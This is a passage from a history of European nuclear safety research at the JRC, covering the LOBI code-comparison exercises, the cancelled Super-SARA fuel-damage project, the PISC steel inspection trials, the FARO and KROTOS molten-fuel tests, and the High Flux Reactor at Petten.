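Anyone using a system code has to make many choices, such as how finely to divide up the pipes and how easily water escapes through the break. An analyst who knows the result of a test can adjust these choices until the calculation fits. In a 1984 exercise on a Swedish rig, several participants compared their predictions with the measurements and then openly improved the match by correcting input errors, changing a multiplier for the flow through the break or dividing up the system differently.

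The Swedish exercise was one of the NEA's International Standard Problems, in which institutions calculate the same experiment with their own codes and compare the results with measurements. Helmut Karwat explains in the NEA's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000) that participants can see the measurements before they calculate in an open problem, but only after they submit their calculations in a blind one. Of the 46 experiments Karwat counts, Germany contributed twelve, the United States ten and the JRC three.

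Test A2-81 was the basis of International Standard Problem 18, a blind exercise that ran from November 1983 to December 1985. The JRC prepared detailed descriptions of the rig's geometry, instruments, pressure losses and heat losses. Twenty-five institutions from 12 countries took part, compared with seven in the Swedish exercise. The quantities they had to predict included pressures, water levels, rod temperatures and the amount of water left in the circuit.

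With a few exceptions, the calculations predicted the overall course of the accident well. They were less accurate on local details, such as where the water collected, when the bends before the pumps cleared, and how cold emergency water mixed with steam. Institutions using the same version of the same code also submitted very different results. The NEA attributed this to the user's large influence on the results and saw a need for detailed guidelines. For a regulator, this means a good code is not enough to make a safety case reliable, because the error also depends on who runs the code.

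The University of Pisa's calculation with RELAP4, an American code, was so close to the data that people asked whether the Pisa team had known the results beforehand. D'Auria (1985), in *OECD CSNI ISP 18*, maintains that they had not. (The summary of that report describes the test as having no high-pressure injection, but both NEA accounts describe it as partly in operation.) The match was surprising because RELAP4 was an old code with known faults. The JRC had already found that it went wrong in the later stages of large-break tests, partly because it could not model how steam and water separate. But this test simulated a small break, which is a different accident, and the Pisa team may have been skilful, lucky or both. With 25 institutions taking part, one very close result is not much evidence about the code.

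The suspicion does point to a weakness of blind exercises: everyone has to trust the host. Here the JRC ran the rig, held the data and wrote the comparison report.

### Who used the data

Much of LOBI's value to regulators came indirectly, through the codes, most clearly in France. The nuclear safety institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) directed the French work on LOBI, and the reactor manufacturer Framatome took part. They used the tests to check several codes, including CATHARE, which France was developing for its own reactors, and intended to use the findings in accident calculations for power stations. The link with France lasted until the programme ended. In 1990 the JRC received CATHARE 2 under a contract with the CEA, and by the end of 1991 it had compared the code's calculations with the results of test A2-81 and of another 1% break test that had no emergency injection.

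RELAP5, the American successor to RELAP4, had many users in Europe. In Italy, D'Auria and Galassi tested it on A2-81, another small break and a burst steam generator tube, among other accidents (*Assessment of the RELAP5/MOD2 Code on the Basis of Experiments Performed*, 1990). Some institutions in the blind exercise used DRUFAN, a German code. Its user in Germany was GRS, the country's technical support organisation.

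ANPA, then Italy's nuclear regulator, also worked directly with the data. Fiore and Marsili (1999), in *Test LOBI–BL06*, used RELAP5 to analyse another 1% break, in which the main pumps kept running until very late. Running pumps push water towards the break, so when operators stop them can affect how much is left to cool the core. They also estimated the uncertainty of their calculation, using a method developed at Pisa. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the report under an international programme for testing and maintaining its computer codes, and also published a similar analysis of test BL-44 by Giannotti and others from the universities of Pisa and Genoa.

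It is harder to find a licence that a LOBI test changed. A regulator would normally see the test only as one of many checks on a code, which a manufacturer would then use for a different plant. The evidence that LOBI was useful is therefore mostly that people kept using its results. BL-06, the test that ANPA analysed, was one of the last four that the JRC ran, in 1991, and the analysis appeared eight years later. *Consistent Post-Test Calculations for LOCA Scenarios in LOBI Integral Facility* (2012) recalculated three of the tests to help analysts build better models of real power stations.

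One of those three came from the German series, so the restrictions had evidently loosened by then. In the early 1980s they still limited access to the results. By the end of 1982 the JRC had documented the results in 39 confidential communications and two technical notes, all with restricted distribution. Denmark's Risø laboratory had to withhold some of its own reports on code testing because they contained data from LOBI and an American facility.

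The JRC and the NEA opened up access to the test results in stages. From 1988 onwards, the NEA's data bank added data from the tests, including some from the German series, and supplied them on magnetic tape. After the rig closed, several member states asked for a way to keep using the results, and the JRC planned a LOBI Data Users Club for 1992. In 2000 the JRC created STRESA, an online database of results from its large experiments, which it says is open only to registered users. The NEA has since set up an expert group to decide which experimental data from nuclear safety research most need preserving and how to preserve them, as it explains in *Preservation of key experimental datasets for nuclear safety* (2026).

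## The Super-SARA test programme and its cancellation in 1983

LOBI had no nuclear fuel, so its tests could show how a reactor loses its water but not what then happens to the fuel. To study this, the JRC launched the Super-SARA project in 1975. It planned to put bundles of fuel rods inside the ESSOR reactor at Ispra, deprive them of cooling, and let them burst, oxidise and in some tests melt. The Council ended the project in 1983, about three years before the first test was due.

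### Damaging real fuel on purpose

ESSOR had room for a large experiment because Euratom had built it to test full-size fuel channels for the abandoned ORGEL design. Super-SARA's test section was a vertical tube about 8.5 metres long and 11 centimetres wide inside, which would hold 36 fuel rods in a six-by-six square. Water or steam would flow past the rods at the pressure and temperature of a power station, and a second tube around the first would be a safety barrier. Neutrons from ESSOR would split uranium in the test rods, so the rods would produce their own heat, as fuel does in a power reactor.

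The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was cooperating in the project, had a contractor, EG&G Idaho, check whether the small-break tests would work. Broughton, Liu and Garner (1980), in *Feasibility Analysis for the SUPER-SARA Small Break LOCA/Flow Starvation Test Program*, describe what should happen to fuel when the water around it slowly boils away:

- Above about 630°C, the zirconium alloy cladding can swell and burst, if the gas inside the rod is at a higher pressure than the steam outside.
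- Above about 830°C, steam oxidises the cladding quickly enough to matter. This makes the metal brittle and releases more heat.
- Near 2,000°C, the cladding melts and may dissolve some of the uranium fuel. The mixture runs down, solidifies lower in the bundle and can block the channels between the rods.
- When emergency water finally arrives, the brittle rods will probably shatter into a bed of rubble, which may be hard to cool.

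An electrically heated rig can reproduce some of this if its builders put real cladding around the heaters. The end of the sequence is much harder to imitate, because a broken heater stops giving off heat, while ESSOR's neutrons would have kept heating the fuel after it collapsed. Electric heaters also contain no fission products, the radioactive fragments that make a reactor accident dangerous to people outside the plant.

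The ESSOR staff planned to separate the kinds of damage by controlling the pressure. The cladding would swell if the pressure was higher inside the rods, and oxidise without swelling if it was higher outside. Other tests would combine the two, one after the other or together. The target temperatures for the hottest cladding were about 1,430°C and 2,030°C. Some tests would end with slow cooling, which would preserve the bundle's shape so that staff could examine it in hot cells. The rest would end with a rush of cold water to shatter the rods, so that staff could find out whether a small flow could keep the rubble cool. The wider programme also included the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident that licensing rules assumed.

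Broughton and colleagues concluded that the small-break tests were feasible, within limits. The target temperatures would be easy to reach if the bundle started in flowing steam, but harder if it started in water that then boiled away. The JRC wanted a metre of water to remain at the bottom of the two-metre rods, but the calculations gave half a metre at most. Raising the flow to keep more water in the bundle also put more droplets into the steam, and these cooled the cladding too much. The corner rods were up to 240 degrees cooler than the innermost ones because they lost heat to the wall around the bundle, whereas fuel in the middle of a real core has no cold wall beside it.

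The calculations also produced an absurd result, in which the cladding temperature fell by about 550 degrees over 35 centimetres of rod and then rose again higher up. The analysts traced this to the code's abrupt switch from one way of calculating heat transfer to another. Codes for this kind of accident were evidently still immature, which was a fair argument for collecting data to check them against.

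EG&G and the ESSOR staff did not fully agree on what to test. The Americans wanted to concentrate on the highest temperatures and on the effect of heating the rods faster or slower. Experts from the member states also disagreed about the order of the 21 planned tests and whether all of them were worth doing.

### The growing bill

When the Council adopted the JRC's programme for 1980 to 1983, it provisionally set aside 40.6 million units of account for the second phase of Super-SARA. The project was due for another review before the end of 1980, according to the European Commission's booklet on the programme (1980). Italy was paying to build the test circuit.

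By the autumn of 1982, the estimate for the whole programme was about 300 million ECU (the accounting currency that had replaced the unit of account) over ten years. This figure comes from *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy and Research* (Pedini, 1982), which the European Parliament used to form its opinion on the project. This estimate and the earlier one do not cover the same work, so the sevenfold difference is not simply a rise in cost. But Mario Pedini, who supported Super-SARA, acknowledged that the JRC's 1980 estimate had been unrealistically low and that the JRC had stood by it in 1981.

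The European Commission's *Revision of the current JRC programme for 1983* (1982), dated 17 November, asked the Council for another 27.5 million ECU for 1982 and 1983. Annual spending would then rise from about 17 million ECU to about 30 million in each year from 1984 to 1986, or about 90 million over the three years. At its peak, the project would need about 100 more staff than the JRC's ceiling of 2,260 allowed. In 1986, eleven years after the launch, the project would receive its operating licence, ESSOR would restart, and the first tests in the reactor would show whether the project was feasible.

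Delay caused some of the increase. The JRC lacked the money to build the test circuit but had not been told to stop. It could not sign the main contracts with Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory responsible for the work, so it gave Harwell a series of short contracts, which tempted the laboratory to move its teams to other projects. At Ispra, 160 people who worked on the reactor, its laboratories and the project had no clear instructions, while the cost of maintaining the installations kept rising.

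### The case for going on

Pedini's committee recommended the project unanimously in October 1982, with four abstentions. One of its arguments compared the cost of Super-SARA with the cost of the reactors the tests might make safer. Member states would probably build about 20 light-water reactors during the programme, for some 30,000 million ECU. Pedini described the cost of Super-SARA as a tenth of this, but it was a hundredth, so the comparison favoured the project more than the report claimed. It still did not show that the tests would change those reactors. Many of them would already have been designed when the results arrived, because the first were due in 1986 and the last several years later.

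Pedini also expected Super-SARA to give Europe data it could trade. The United States had its own experiments on damaged cores, and Pedini doubted that it would share the results with individual European countries, but thought it might share them with Euratom in return for data from Ispra. This was one of the better arguments for a Community project, but it depended on the Americans wanting the data, and Pedini thought that someone should find out how much they wanted it.

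Above all, supporters thought Super-SARA suited Ispra. The reactor and its laboratories for radioactive materials already existed, and the JRC had experience of accident research from LOBI. Pedini thought that Ispra had no future with non-nuclear work alone, and that a nuclear safety programme that left ESSOR idle would be poor administration. According to the Commission, ESSOR could be used only for irradiating bundles of fuel rods, so the choice was to go ahead with Super-SARA or close the reactor.

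The Commission warned the Council that ending the project would waste what the Community had already spent. The Community had invested about 300 million ECU in ESSOR at current prices and another 70 million directly in Super-SARA. It had also spent about 7 million on guarding the site that would have been unnecessary without the project. None of this money could be recovered, whatever the Council decided. The costs that still depended on the decision were about 7 million for winding up the project in 1983 and about 23 million for decommissioning ESSOR, though by March 1983 the Commission had an estimate of 46.5 million for dismantling the reactor completely. Even with the higher figure, stopping would cost less than two more years of Super-SARA, and the Community would eventually have to pay for decommissioning ESSOR anyway.

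### The doubts of the governments

The British government had reservations from early on. In November 1979, eight months after the accident at Three Mile Island had made damaged fuel an urgent concern, a member of parliament asked why Britain was not supporting the project. The energy minister, Norman Lamont, replied that the subject was important but that other facilities existed or were under construction. He was not convinced that Super-SARA was cost-effective or that it was the best use of the money within reactor safety. Several other member states had voiced concern at the last meeting of research ministers, according to his answer in Hansard (1979), the official record of the British parliament. The ministers discussed the JRC's programme twice that autumn without reaching a final decision.

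Super-SARA belonged to the JRC's common programme, unlike the High Flux Reactor, which only West Germany and the Netherlands then had to fund. Neither Britain nor any other country could therefore withdraw on its own, as another minister explained in Hansard (1983). A government that disliked the project had to persuade the others to stop it.

Other governments worried about the rest of the JRC's work. In August 1982 the Commission had proposed to pay for part of Super-SARA by cutting research on fast reactors and radioactive waste. Parliament wanted the project but objected to the cuts, and by November the Commission had dropped them for 1983.

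Parliament's budget committee also objected to the Commission's staffing plan, which would move 38 JRC posts to the Commission's own payroll and then create 38 new ones at the JRC. Twenty of the people concerned were accountants, whom the Community's auditors wanted to be independent of the JRC's management. The committee accepted this reason for moving them but opposed the extra staff, and complained that the Commission had not properly justified its requests for posts and money.

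### Three experts and a quick ending

In November 1982 the Commission thought that the Council was coming round to supporting Super-SARA. It drafted a conclusion for the ministers to adopt, which included a decision to continue the project. But the ministers had asked for an outside opinion, and in December three nuclear scientists examined Super-SARA: Professors Birkhofer of West Germany, Holm of Denmark and Teillac of France.

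The experts found that the project would add only modestly to knowledge of reactor safety, offered little benefit for its cost and might well go far over budget. This summary comes from a British minister's answer in Hansard (1983), and the British government had an interest in reporting the criticism. But the Commission did not dispute the experts' conclusions in its next paper to the Council, and it took up one of their recommendations.

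Earlier reviewers had been more favourable. According to Parliament's budget committee, independent experts had agreed that Super-SARA was useful and feasible and that Ispra could carry it out. American consultants had also supported the estimate of 300 million ECU. The two sets of opinions can be partly reconciled, because an experiment can be useful and feasible and still be a poor way to spend 300 million ECU. Governments had been asking since 1979 whether the project was worth the money. The experts and the consultants did differ on the likely cost, and the experts had reason to be cautious because the JRC had already got its estimates badly wrong.

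When the research ministers met on 8 February 1983, few supported continuing the project with much more money and staff. They asked the Commission for a programme without Super-SARA and for better management of the JRC. The Commission replied on 3 March, and a week later the Council accepted its alternative as a satisfactory basis for Ispra's work and ended the project, according to a later answer in Hansard (1983). This was about three months after the experts' review and followed more than three years without a firm decision.

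### Safety in general

The European Commission acknowledged in *The Future Activities of the Joint Research Centre* (1983) that the Community still needed the information that Super-SARA would have provided. To get it, the Commission proposed that an international team analyse the results of major tests around the world, as the three experts had recommended. These included PHEBUS in France, NRU in Canada, PBF in the United States and the JRC's own LOBI.

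The new main theme was safety, both nuclear and non-nuclear, which was to take up more than 60% of the JRC's work. Researchers would use LOBI to study a wider range of faults and how operators interact with the machinery. Others would study whether a reactor's containment building could withstand explosions and earthquakes, and how well it would hold back radioactive material. The Commission also wanted to apply methods from the nuclear industry to dangerous chemical plants. Engineers who had calculated how often a reactor's valves and pumps would fail could do the same for a chemical plant, and people who had studied leaks from nuclear waste stores could study leaks from industrial waste stores. To show why this work was needed, the Commission cited Seveso, the town near Milan where an accident at a chemical plant had contaminated the soil in 1976.

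The 90 members of the Super-SARA team would move to this work straight away, with 40 going to reactor safety, 40 to non-nuclear safety and 10 to the safety of the nuclear fuel cycle. After penalties for broken contracts, the cancellation also freed about 21 million ECU, which the Commission wanted to spend on shutting down ESSOR and on other nuclear safety research. It proposed a shutdown that it could later reverse.

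The Commission asked for 2,260 staff and 174 million ECU a year for the JRC as a whole from 1984 to 1987, about the same as before. The Council adopted a programme for those years on 22 December 1983.

The Commission also asked the Council to give the JRC powers over technical and managerial decisions comparable with those of CERN and of JET, the European fusion experiment in England. Such powers might have helped with the Harwell contracts, which the JRC had been unable to sign because it had no approved budget. But they would not have settled whether the governments wanted the experiment. CERN and JET had an advantage here because their members had joined in order to build particular machines.

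### Why Super-SARA failed

The science was respectable, but by 1983 reactors in three other countries could provide much of the same information, and laboratories were finding ways to do without a reactor. *Large Bundle PWR Test CORA-7* (Hagen, Hofmann and colleagues, 1998) reports on one of a series of later experiments at Karlsruhe that studied damage to fuel elements outside a reactor at 1,200 to 2,400°C, a range that includes both of Super-SARA's target temperatures. These tests could not show everything that ESSOR might have, such as how rubble behaves while fission is still heating it, but what ESSOR might have added was small for the price.

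Slow decisions made this worse. If the Council had approved the full budget in 1979, the first tests might have come several years earlier, when fewer results were available from elsewhere, and the JRC would have spent less on keeping teams and equipment waiting. But it seems more likely that a quicker Council would have rejected the project. The governments' main objection in 1979 was that the money might do more good in other safety research, and the experts' main objection in 1982 was much the same. The JRC's poor estimates also contributed to the delay, because they made it hard for anyone to commit to the project.

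Ispra's need for a large project best explains why Super-SARA lasted as long as it did. The Community owned a big reactor with almost no other use, at a site that employed many people to support it, and much of the case for the experiment was that it would keep them busy. That need remained after the Council cancelled the project. In the paper that set out Super-SARA's replacement, the Commission offered Ispra as a home for other large machines, including a European synchrotron, two fusion devices and a giant shaking table for earthquake tests. The Commission explained that Ispra was expensive to run because the site had been planned for much more ambitious programmes than it had.

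## Steel inspection trials and molten-fuel tests at Ispra, from the 1970s to about 2000

Two other safety programmes at Ispra did not use a reactor. In the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), inspectors from many countries tried to find flaws in thick steel blocks. At the FARO and KROTOS rigs, engineers melted reactor fuel and poured it into water to learn when the mixture explodes. PISC began before Super-SARA ended and suited the JRC's 1983 turn towards safety in general. Testing at Ispra with FARO and KROTOS stopped in 1999, ending the site's large reactor-safety experiments.

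### Finding cracks with sound

A reactor vessel's steel wall is about 20 centimetres thick, and inspectors search it for cracks with ultrasound. A probe on the surface sends a pulse into the steel, a crack reflects some of it, and the delay of the echo shows how far away the crack is. Harmless irregularities in the metal also reflect sound, so inspectors ignore weak echoes. They judge an echo's strength by comparing it with the echo from an artificial flaw at the same distance in a calibration block. With a threshold of 50%, they record only echoes at least half as strong as this reference. Lowering the threshold to 20% adds many more echoes, most of which may not matter.

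Section XI of the American ASME code, which inspectors in other countries also followed, contained a procedure of this kind. The first PISC trial tested a version of it on three steel plates, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Plate inspection programme, PISC* (1979). The procedure performed rather poorly, but the trial also had faults, because some of the flaws in the plates overlapped and too few were of intermediate size. A few teams also tried alternative procedures, which looked more promising.

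Sources give different dates for the start of PISC. CORDIS's *Research programme (Euratom, EEC) to be implemented by the Joint Research Centre* gives 1979, but the report on the first trial came out that year, so the work must have started earlier. A conference abstract, *Evaluation of the Sizing Results of 12 Flaws of the Full Scale* (1994), gives the more plausible date of 1974.

### Fifty teams and 120 flaws

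The second trial, PISC II, was much larger. In *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*, the JRC's Crutzen describes four heavy steel assemblies containing 120 flaws, most of them imitations of the damage a reactor suffers in service. Two of the assemblies reproduced a nozzle, the place where a pipe joins the vessel. The assemblies travelled among 50 teams in 15 countries for two and a half years, and all were back at Ispra by September 1984. The teams did not know where the flaws were. Afterwards, specialists cut the steel open to establish what each team should have found.

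The JRC managed the trial, and its inspection laboratories acted as referee. The Commission paid for this from its research budget, while the participating countries supplied the assemblies, the teams and expert advice. Representatives of all 15 countries supervised the JRC under OECD rules, with a chairman from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. At least one team inspected power stations routinely, up to 20 times a year, and a poor score could have damaged such a business. It helped that the JRC had no inspection service to sell and did not belong to any of the competing countries.

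### How the procedures performed

A team had to find each flaw and then measure it well enough to decide whether it was too serious to leave in the steel. The main results were:

| Procedure | Finding flaws | Rejecting serious flaws | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME type, 50% threshold | Least reliable | Least reliable | Fewest echoes to examine |
| ASME type, 20% threshold | Better | Better, but never perfect | Many more echoes to examine |
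| Special procedures | Nearly perfect | Perfect on the best-studied assembly, after adding 3 to 6 mm to each measurement | Usually several weeks of data handling by expert staff |

The added millimetres are a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 20 millimetres and a team measures a 22-millimetre crack as 18. Adding 5 makes it 23, so the team correctly rejects the steel. A margin cannot help if the team misses the crack altogether, which is why the ASME procedures never reached a perfect score. A margin also leads inspectors to reject some steel that is safe.

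Many of the special procedures used time-of-flight diffraction, which measures when sound arrives and largely ignores how loud it is. One probe sends a pulse and another receives it, and each end of a crack scatters a faint signal towards the receiver. If the crack is midway between two probes that are 2s apart, the depth d of each end is

d = √((v × t / 2)² − s²)

where v is the speed of sound in steel and t is the travel time. Take probes 120 millimetres apart and a speed of 5.9 millimetres per microsecond. Signals after 22.0 and 25.4 microseconds put the two ends at depths of about 25 and 45 millimetres, so the crack is 20 millimetres high. The strength of an echo gives no such direct measurement, since a large crack at an awkward angle may return less sound than a small one facing the probe.

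Expert teams that take weeks are of limited use when a power station is waiting to restart. But one team scanned an assembly in less than an hour and quickly produced good results, so good inspection did not have to be slow. The standard procedure was also easy to improve. Adding a probe that sends its beam at 70 degrees, just below the surface, most improved the detection of cracks near the vessel's inner lining, where they are most dangerous. A 70-degree probe and a 45-degree probe together did about as well as a set of four. Using more probes would have raised the detection rate by a few per cent but also caused more needless rejections.

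### Why measuring was harder than finding

Smooth cracks with sharp edges, such as those caused by metal fatigue, were the hardest flaws to inspect because they reflect sound like a mirror, often away from the probe. The worst case in the trial was such a crack, at least 25 millimetres high and close to the lining. Inspectors were liable to underestimate its size, which is dangerous because it makes a serious crack look acceptable.

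Calibration blocks of the time contained rounded flaws, which reflect sound in all directions. An inspector could set up the equipment perfectly on the block and still miss a fatigue crack. Crutzen concluded that a block was suitable for adjusting the instruments but could not show whether the inspection worked.

The specialised techniques measured some flaws perfectly and failed on others, and a group that reviewed the results judged most of the techniques no better than ordinary industrial practice. In 1986 the referees went back to some of the teams and found that people and scanning equipment had caused a large part of the errors, according to *Evaluation of the Sizing Results of 12 Flaws of the Full Scale*. The physics of the methods was mostly sound. These findings fit with the success of the special procedures, which highly qualified staff had carried out.

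PISC II had weaknesses too. Most inspections took place in laboratories, and many teams moved the probe by hand, although machines normally do this in a power station. Most of the flaws were artificial, though the JRC checked that the imitation fatigue cracks reflected sound much as real ones did.

### New rules for inspectors

The 1986 edition of ASME Section XI drew on the results of PISC II, but the third trial, PISC III, found that inspectors following the new edition could still miss flaws that mattered. PISC III also covered stainless steel, whose coarse grains scatter sound. *PISC III capability study on wrought-to-wrought austenitic steel welds* reports that the JRC's Petten site and an American national laboratory studied welds in this steel together, using six assemblies that contained stress-corrosion cracks among other flaws. Eleven teams from seven countries took part in a separate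 study of cast steel. The inspection trials of PISC III closed with a meeting at Petten in March 1994.

The larger change was that inspectors increasingly had to prove that their whole method worked, including the people and equipment. In Europe this is called inspection qualification, and a network called ENIQ developed a common approach to it. The documents listed in SNETP's *ENIQ reports* describe the network's first pilot study. The organisers defined the inspection task, wrote the procedure and prepared a technical justification explaining why they expected the procedure to work. They then carried out a qualification and a simulated power station inspection, and cut up the test pieces to check the results. ENIQ has since published guidance on inspection systems that use machine learning.

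Qualification has not ended doubts about ultrasonic inspection. A JRC paper, *Final Results of the NESC-III Non Destructive Testing Blind Round Robin Trials* (2015), explains that stress-corrosion cracks with complicated shapes had again raised questions about the method, which led to another blind trial.

### How melted fuel can make water explode

If a reactor core melts, it becomes corium, a mixture of uranium oxide, zirconium oxide and metal at well over 2,000°C. Corium may fall into water at the bottom of the reactor vessel, or melt through the vessel and fall into water underneath. The water may then boil and cool the corium without much violence, or it may explode into steam.

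In a steam explosion, the melt breaks up into drops as it falls through the water, and a film of steam around each drop slows the loss of heat. Then a disturbance collapses the film somewhere in the mixture. Water touches the melt there, and the drops shatter into fine particles with a much larger surface area. These boil the surrounding water almost instantly, which creates a pressure wave that collapses the films nearby. The process can spread through the mixture faster than the steam can escape.

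In 1975 an American risk study drew attention to the danger that a steam explosion inside the reactor vessel might throw its lid through the containment building, the last barrier between the reactor and the public. Many reactors already in operation had been licensed before anyone considered this danger, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status Report on Ex-Vessel Steam Explosion* (2018).

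### FARO, the large rig

FARO was built for large amounts of real melt. Its operators melted uranium and zirconium oxides in a furnace at low pressure and let the melt drop into a smaller chamber. They closed a valve behind it and raised the chamber's pressure to match that of the water vessel below. A flap then opened, and the melt fell into the water.

Most of these tests were designed to study cooling, not to provoke an explosion. Magallon, Huhtiniemi and Hohmann (1999), in *Lessons learnt from FARO/TERMOS corium melt quenching experiments*, discuss seven of them, in which 18 to 176 kilograms of melt at about 2,700°C fell into water at its boiling point. They found that the water stripped drops of melt from the sides of the falling stream, which did much to break up large pours.

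By 1995 the JRC could compare pours of 18, 44 and 155 kilograms into water a metre deep, at about 50 times atmospheric pressure. *Status of the FARO/KROTOS melt-coolant interactions tests* reports that the melt lost heat at a similar rate in all three, roughly half a megawatt per kilogram. The 155-kilogram pour therefore briefly gave off nearly 80 megawatts, more than the High Flux Reactor. But half of that melt reached the bottom without breaking up and formed a solid cake, compared with at most 30% in the earlier tests, which included a pour of 125 kilograms into two metres of water. A hot cake like this could melt the floor of the vessel.

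The engineers also used FARO to test how far melt would spread across a floor, since a thin layer is easier to cool than a deep pool. In 1997 they poured 230 kilograms of melt to represent about 5 tonnes in a power station, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

### KROTOS and the trouble with substitutes

KROTOS was smaller and better suited to studying explosions. A crucible holding 1 to 10 kilograms of melt fell down a tube onto a spike that pierced the crucible's bottom, and the melt ran into a narrow column of water. The operators could leave the mixture alone or try to trigger an explosion with a burst of compressed gas. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI2007 STEX-II* (2010) notes that the risk of an explosion limited the size of the viewing windows, so the cameras could not capture as much as the experimenters wanted.

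Alumina (aluminium oxide) proved a poor substitute for corium in KROTOS, though many laboratories used it because it contains no uranium and is easier to handle. Magallon, Hohmann and Huhtiniemi (1999) report in *Results of recent KROTOS FCI tests* that alumina exploded without a trigger in all five tests in water far below its boiling point. In four tests with warmer water it did not explode by itself, but a trigger could still set it off. Some of the alumina explosions bent the rig's bottom plate and the bolts that held it down.

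Corium, by contrast, produced no steam explosion in any of five tests, according to *FCI experiments in the corium/water system*. The JRC poured 3 kilograms of it into water at atmospheric pressure, with a trigger in some tests and without one in others. The melt broke into pieces about 2 millimetres across and cooled quickly. Four of the tests are weaker evidence because the tube was only 95 millimetres wide, and steam blew part of the melt back out before it could mix with the water. In the fifth, the JRC used a trigger and a tube twice as wide, and there was still no explosion.

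Later tests confirmed that corium and the substitutes differed, but only in degree. At low pressure, corium consistently released less energy. In the last FARO test, in 1999, the JRC used a large amount of melt and a trigger, and made conditions as favourable to an explosion as it could. The test produced an energetic event but no strong steam explosion.

Researchers have several explanations, but the effects are difficult to separate. Alumina is less dense than corium and forms larger drops, with less steam between them to cushion the pressure wave. Liquid alumina may also absorb some of the water. In American tests published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 18.7 kilograms of molten iron and alumina had also exploded spontaneously in cool water. A regulator relying on such results would probably have overestimated the danger. Another study published by the NRC concluded that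 the test material had to have the same composition as the real fuel.

That advice is hard to follow because the composition of corium varies. The KROTOS tests at Ispra used 80% uranium oxide and 20% zirconium oxide. At TROI, a rig in South Korea, a 70:30 mixture of the same oxides exploded spontaneously and more energetically. The reassuring results from Ispra therefore applied to only one kind of melt.

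### What regulators learned

In 1995 a group of experts convened by the American regulator concluded that an explosion in the vessel was very unlikely to breach the containment. The group considered research from many places, so it is hard to tell how much the work at Ispra influenced this judgement.

The effect on computer codes is easier to trace. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asked institutions to calculate the course of one test, the FARO pour of 125 kilograms, as it had with LOBI. Their results differed widely, which showed for the first time how uncertain the codes for melt and water were. Between 2002 and 2005, specialists applied such codes to tests and to two accidents in a typical power reactor. None of the calculated explosions inside the vessel was strong enough to break it. For explosions outside the vessel, the results differed by a factor of 10 to 100, and some were stronger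 than the surrounding walls could withstand. In 2018 the agency still described explosions outside the vessel as an open issue in most countries.

### The end of large experiments at Ispra

The European Commission's *JRC annual report 1999* (2000) announced that FARO had "largely completed its mission" and was closing. Nuclear work had fallen to 27% of the JRC's activities, and its reactor safety staff now spent less time operating large rigs and more time advising the Commission, especially on reactors in countries applying to join the EU.

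The claim about FARO's mission was generous. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency pointed out in its database that the rig had run few tests for the number of conditions that affect the outcome. In 2018 the agency called for new experiments with 80 to 120 kilograms of melt, to bridge the gap between small rigs and a real reactor. It hoped that PLINIUS-2, a planned French facility, would carry them out between 2022 and 2026. FARO had handled larger amounts in the 1990s, but its pours mostly represented conditions inside the vessel and did not settle the new questions. A rig of that size would still have been useful to keep.

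The French atomic energy commission (CEA) bought KROTOS, moved it to Cadarache in southern France in 2005 and had it working again in 2006. From 2007 to 2012, KROTOS and TROI were used for a joint series of tests for the Nuclear Energy Agency.

The remaining work at Ispra was mostly smaller or not nuclear. The European Commission's *JRC Annual Report 2000* (2001) describes the STRESA database, which held results from FARO, KROTOS and LOBI, and staff who supported accident tests in the French Phébus reactor at Cadarache. The site's safeguards laboratories also continued. Its main large test facility was now ELSA, a massive wall that engineers use to push and pull full-size buildings to imitate earthquakes. In 2000 they used it to test two buildings strengthened with carbon fibre.

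### Could national laboratories have done the same?

National bodies could organise inspection trials. The UK Atomic Energy Authority ran its own Defect Detection Trials and presented the results at a meeting in Ispra in 1983. Much later, the NRC published the results of PARENT, in which commercial inspection companies took a blind test and teams without a qualification tried new techniques in an open test.

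The JRC still had an advantage in PISC, because 15 countries had to trust whoever knew the answers and marked the results. The Commission regarded the JRC's independence from national and private interests as crucial to this sort of work. Because the common budget paid for the JRC's role, no single country had to bear the cost or could claim the credit. No direct evidence shows that teams would have refused to take part under a national laboratory, and supervision by all the countries would have protected them to some extent. But an embarrassing score must have been easier to accept from a host with no team of its own to defend.

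The owner's neutrality mattered much less for FARO and KROTOS. A pressure sensor gives the same reading whoever owns the rig, and other laboratories can repeat a test they doubt. The JRC's contribution was to pay for larger tests than others had run. FARO's largest pours were about ten times the size of those in earlier cooling experiments, and national laboratories in the United States and South Korea worked with smaller amounts. A national laboratory could have run the smaller KROTOS tests, since the CEA took over the same rig and continued the work.

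Researchers from other countries could still use KROTOS after it moved to France. Under a Euratom contract, described in the European Commission's *Platform for Improvements in Nuclear Industry and Utility Safety* (2006), the CEA opened its molten-fuel rigs at Cadarache to outside researchers, and a panel chose among seven proposals. A Slovenian team used KROTOS in May 2006 to test whether iron oxide and substitutes for fission products changed how corium reacts with water. Bulgarian and German teams used two of the other rigs. None of the chosen teams could have run its experiment at a facility in its own country.

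## How the High Flux Reactor tests fuel and materials

The High Flux Reactor at Petten has outlasted all the large reactor-safety rigs at Ispra. It started up in 1961 and still runs for most of the year. It irradiates fuel and materials for companies and research institutes and makes isotopes for hospitals. Its operator, NRG, is now part of NRG PALLAS.

### A small core in a deep pool

The reactor produces 45 megawatts of heat, about 1% as much as the Biblis power station on which LOBI was modelled. Its core is about 70 centimetres across and 60 centimetres high. Pumps drive water through the closed tank around the core, and this water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. The tank stands in a deep pool with thick concrete walls, and the pool water shields the people working above.

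Staff can put samples in three places:

- In the core, about 17 of the 81 places in the grid are for experiments and isotope targets. The flux is strongest here, and so is the heating.
- In the reflector, blocks of beryllium around the fuel send escaping neutrons back towards it. Samples here usually receive a lower dose than those among the fuel.
- At the poolside, rigs stand in the water just outside the tank, where staff can move them towards the core or away from it while the reactor is running.

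Horizontal tubes also carry beams of neutrons out of the reactor, which researchers have used to measure the stress left inside welds.

The reactor runs in cycles of about four weeks, with short stops in between for changing fuel and samples. It also has longer maintenance stops, so its planners aim for about 70% of the days in a year. The European Commission's *Operation of the High Flux Reactor in the period 2020-23* (2025), a staff paper, gives the results for four years:

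| Year | Full-power days planned | Full-power days achieved | Main causes of lost days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 262 | 257 | Delays during a long maintenance stop |
| 2021 | 271 | 258 | Faulty equipment before start-up |
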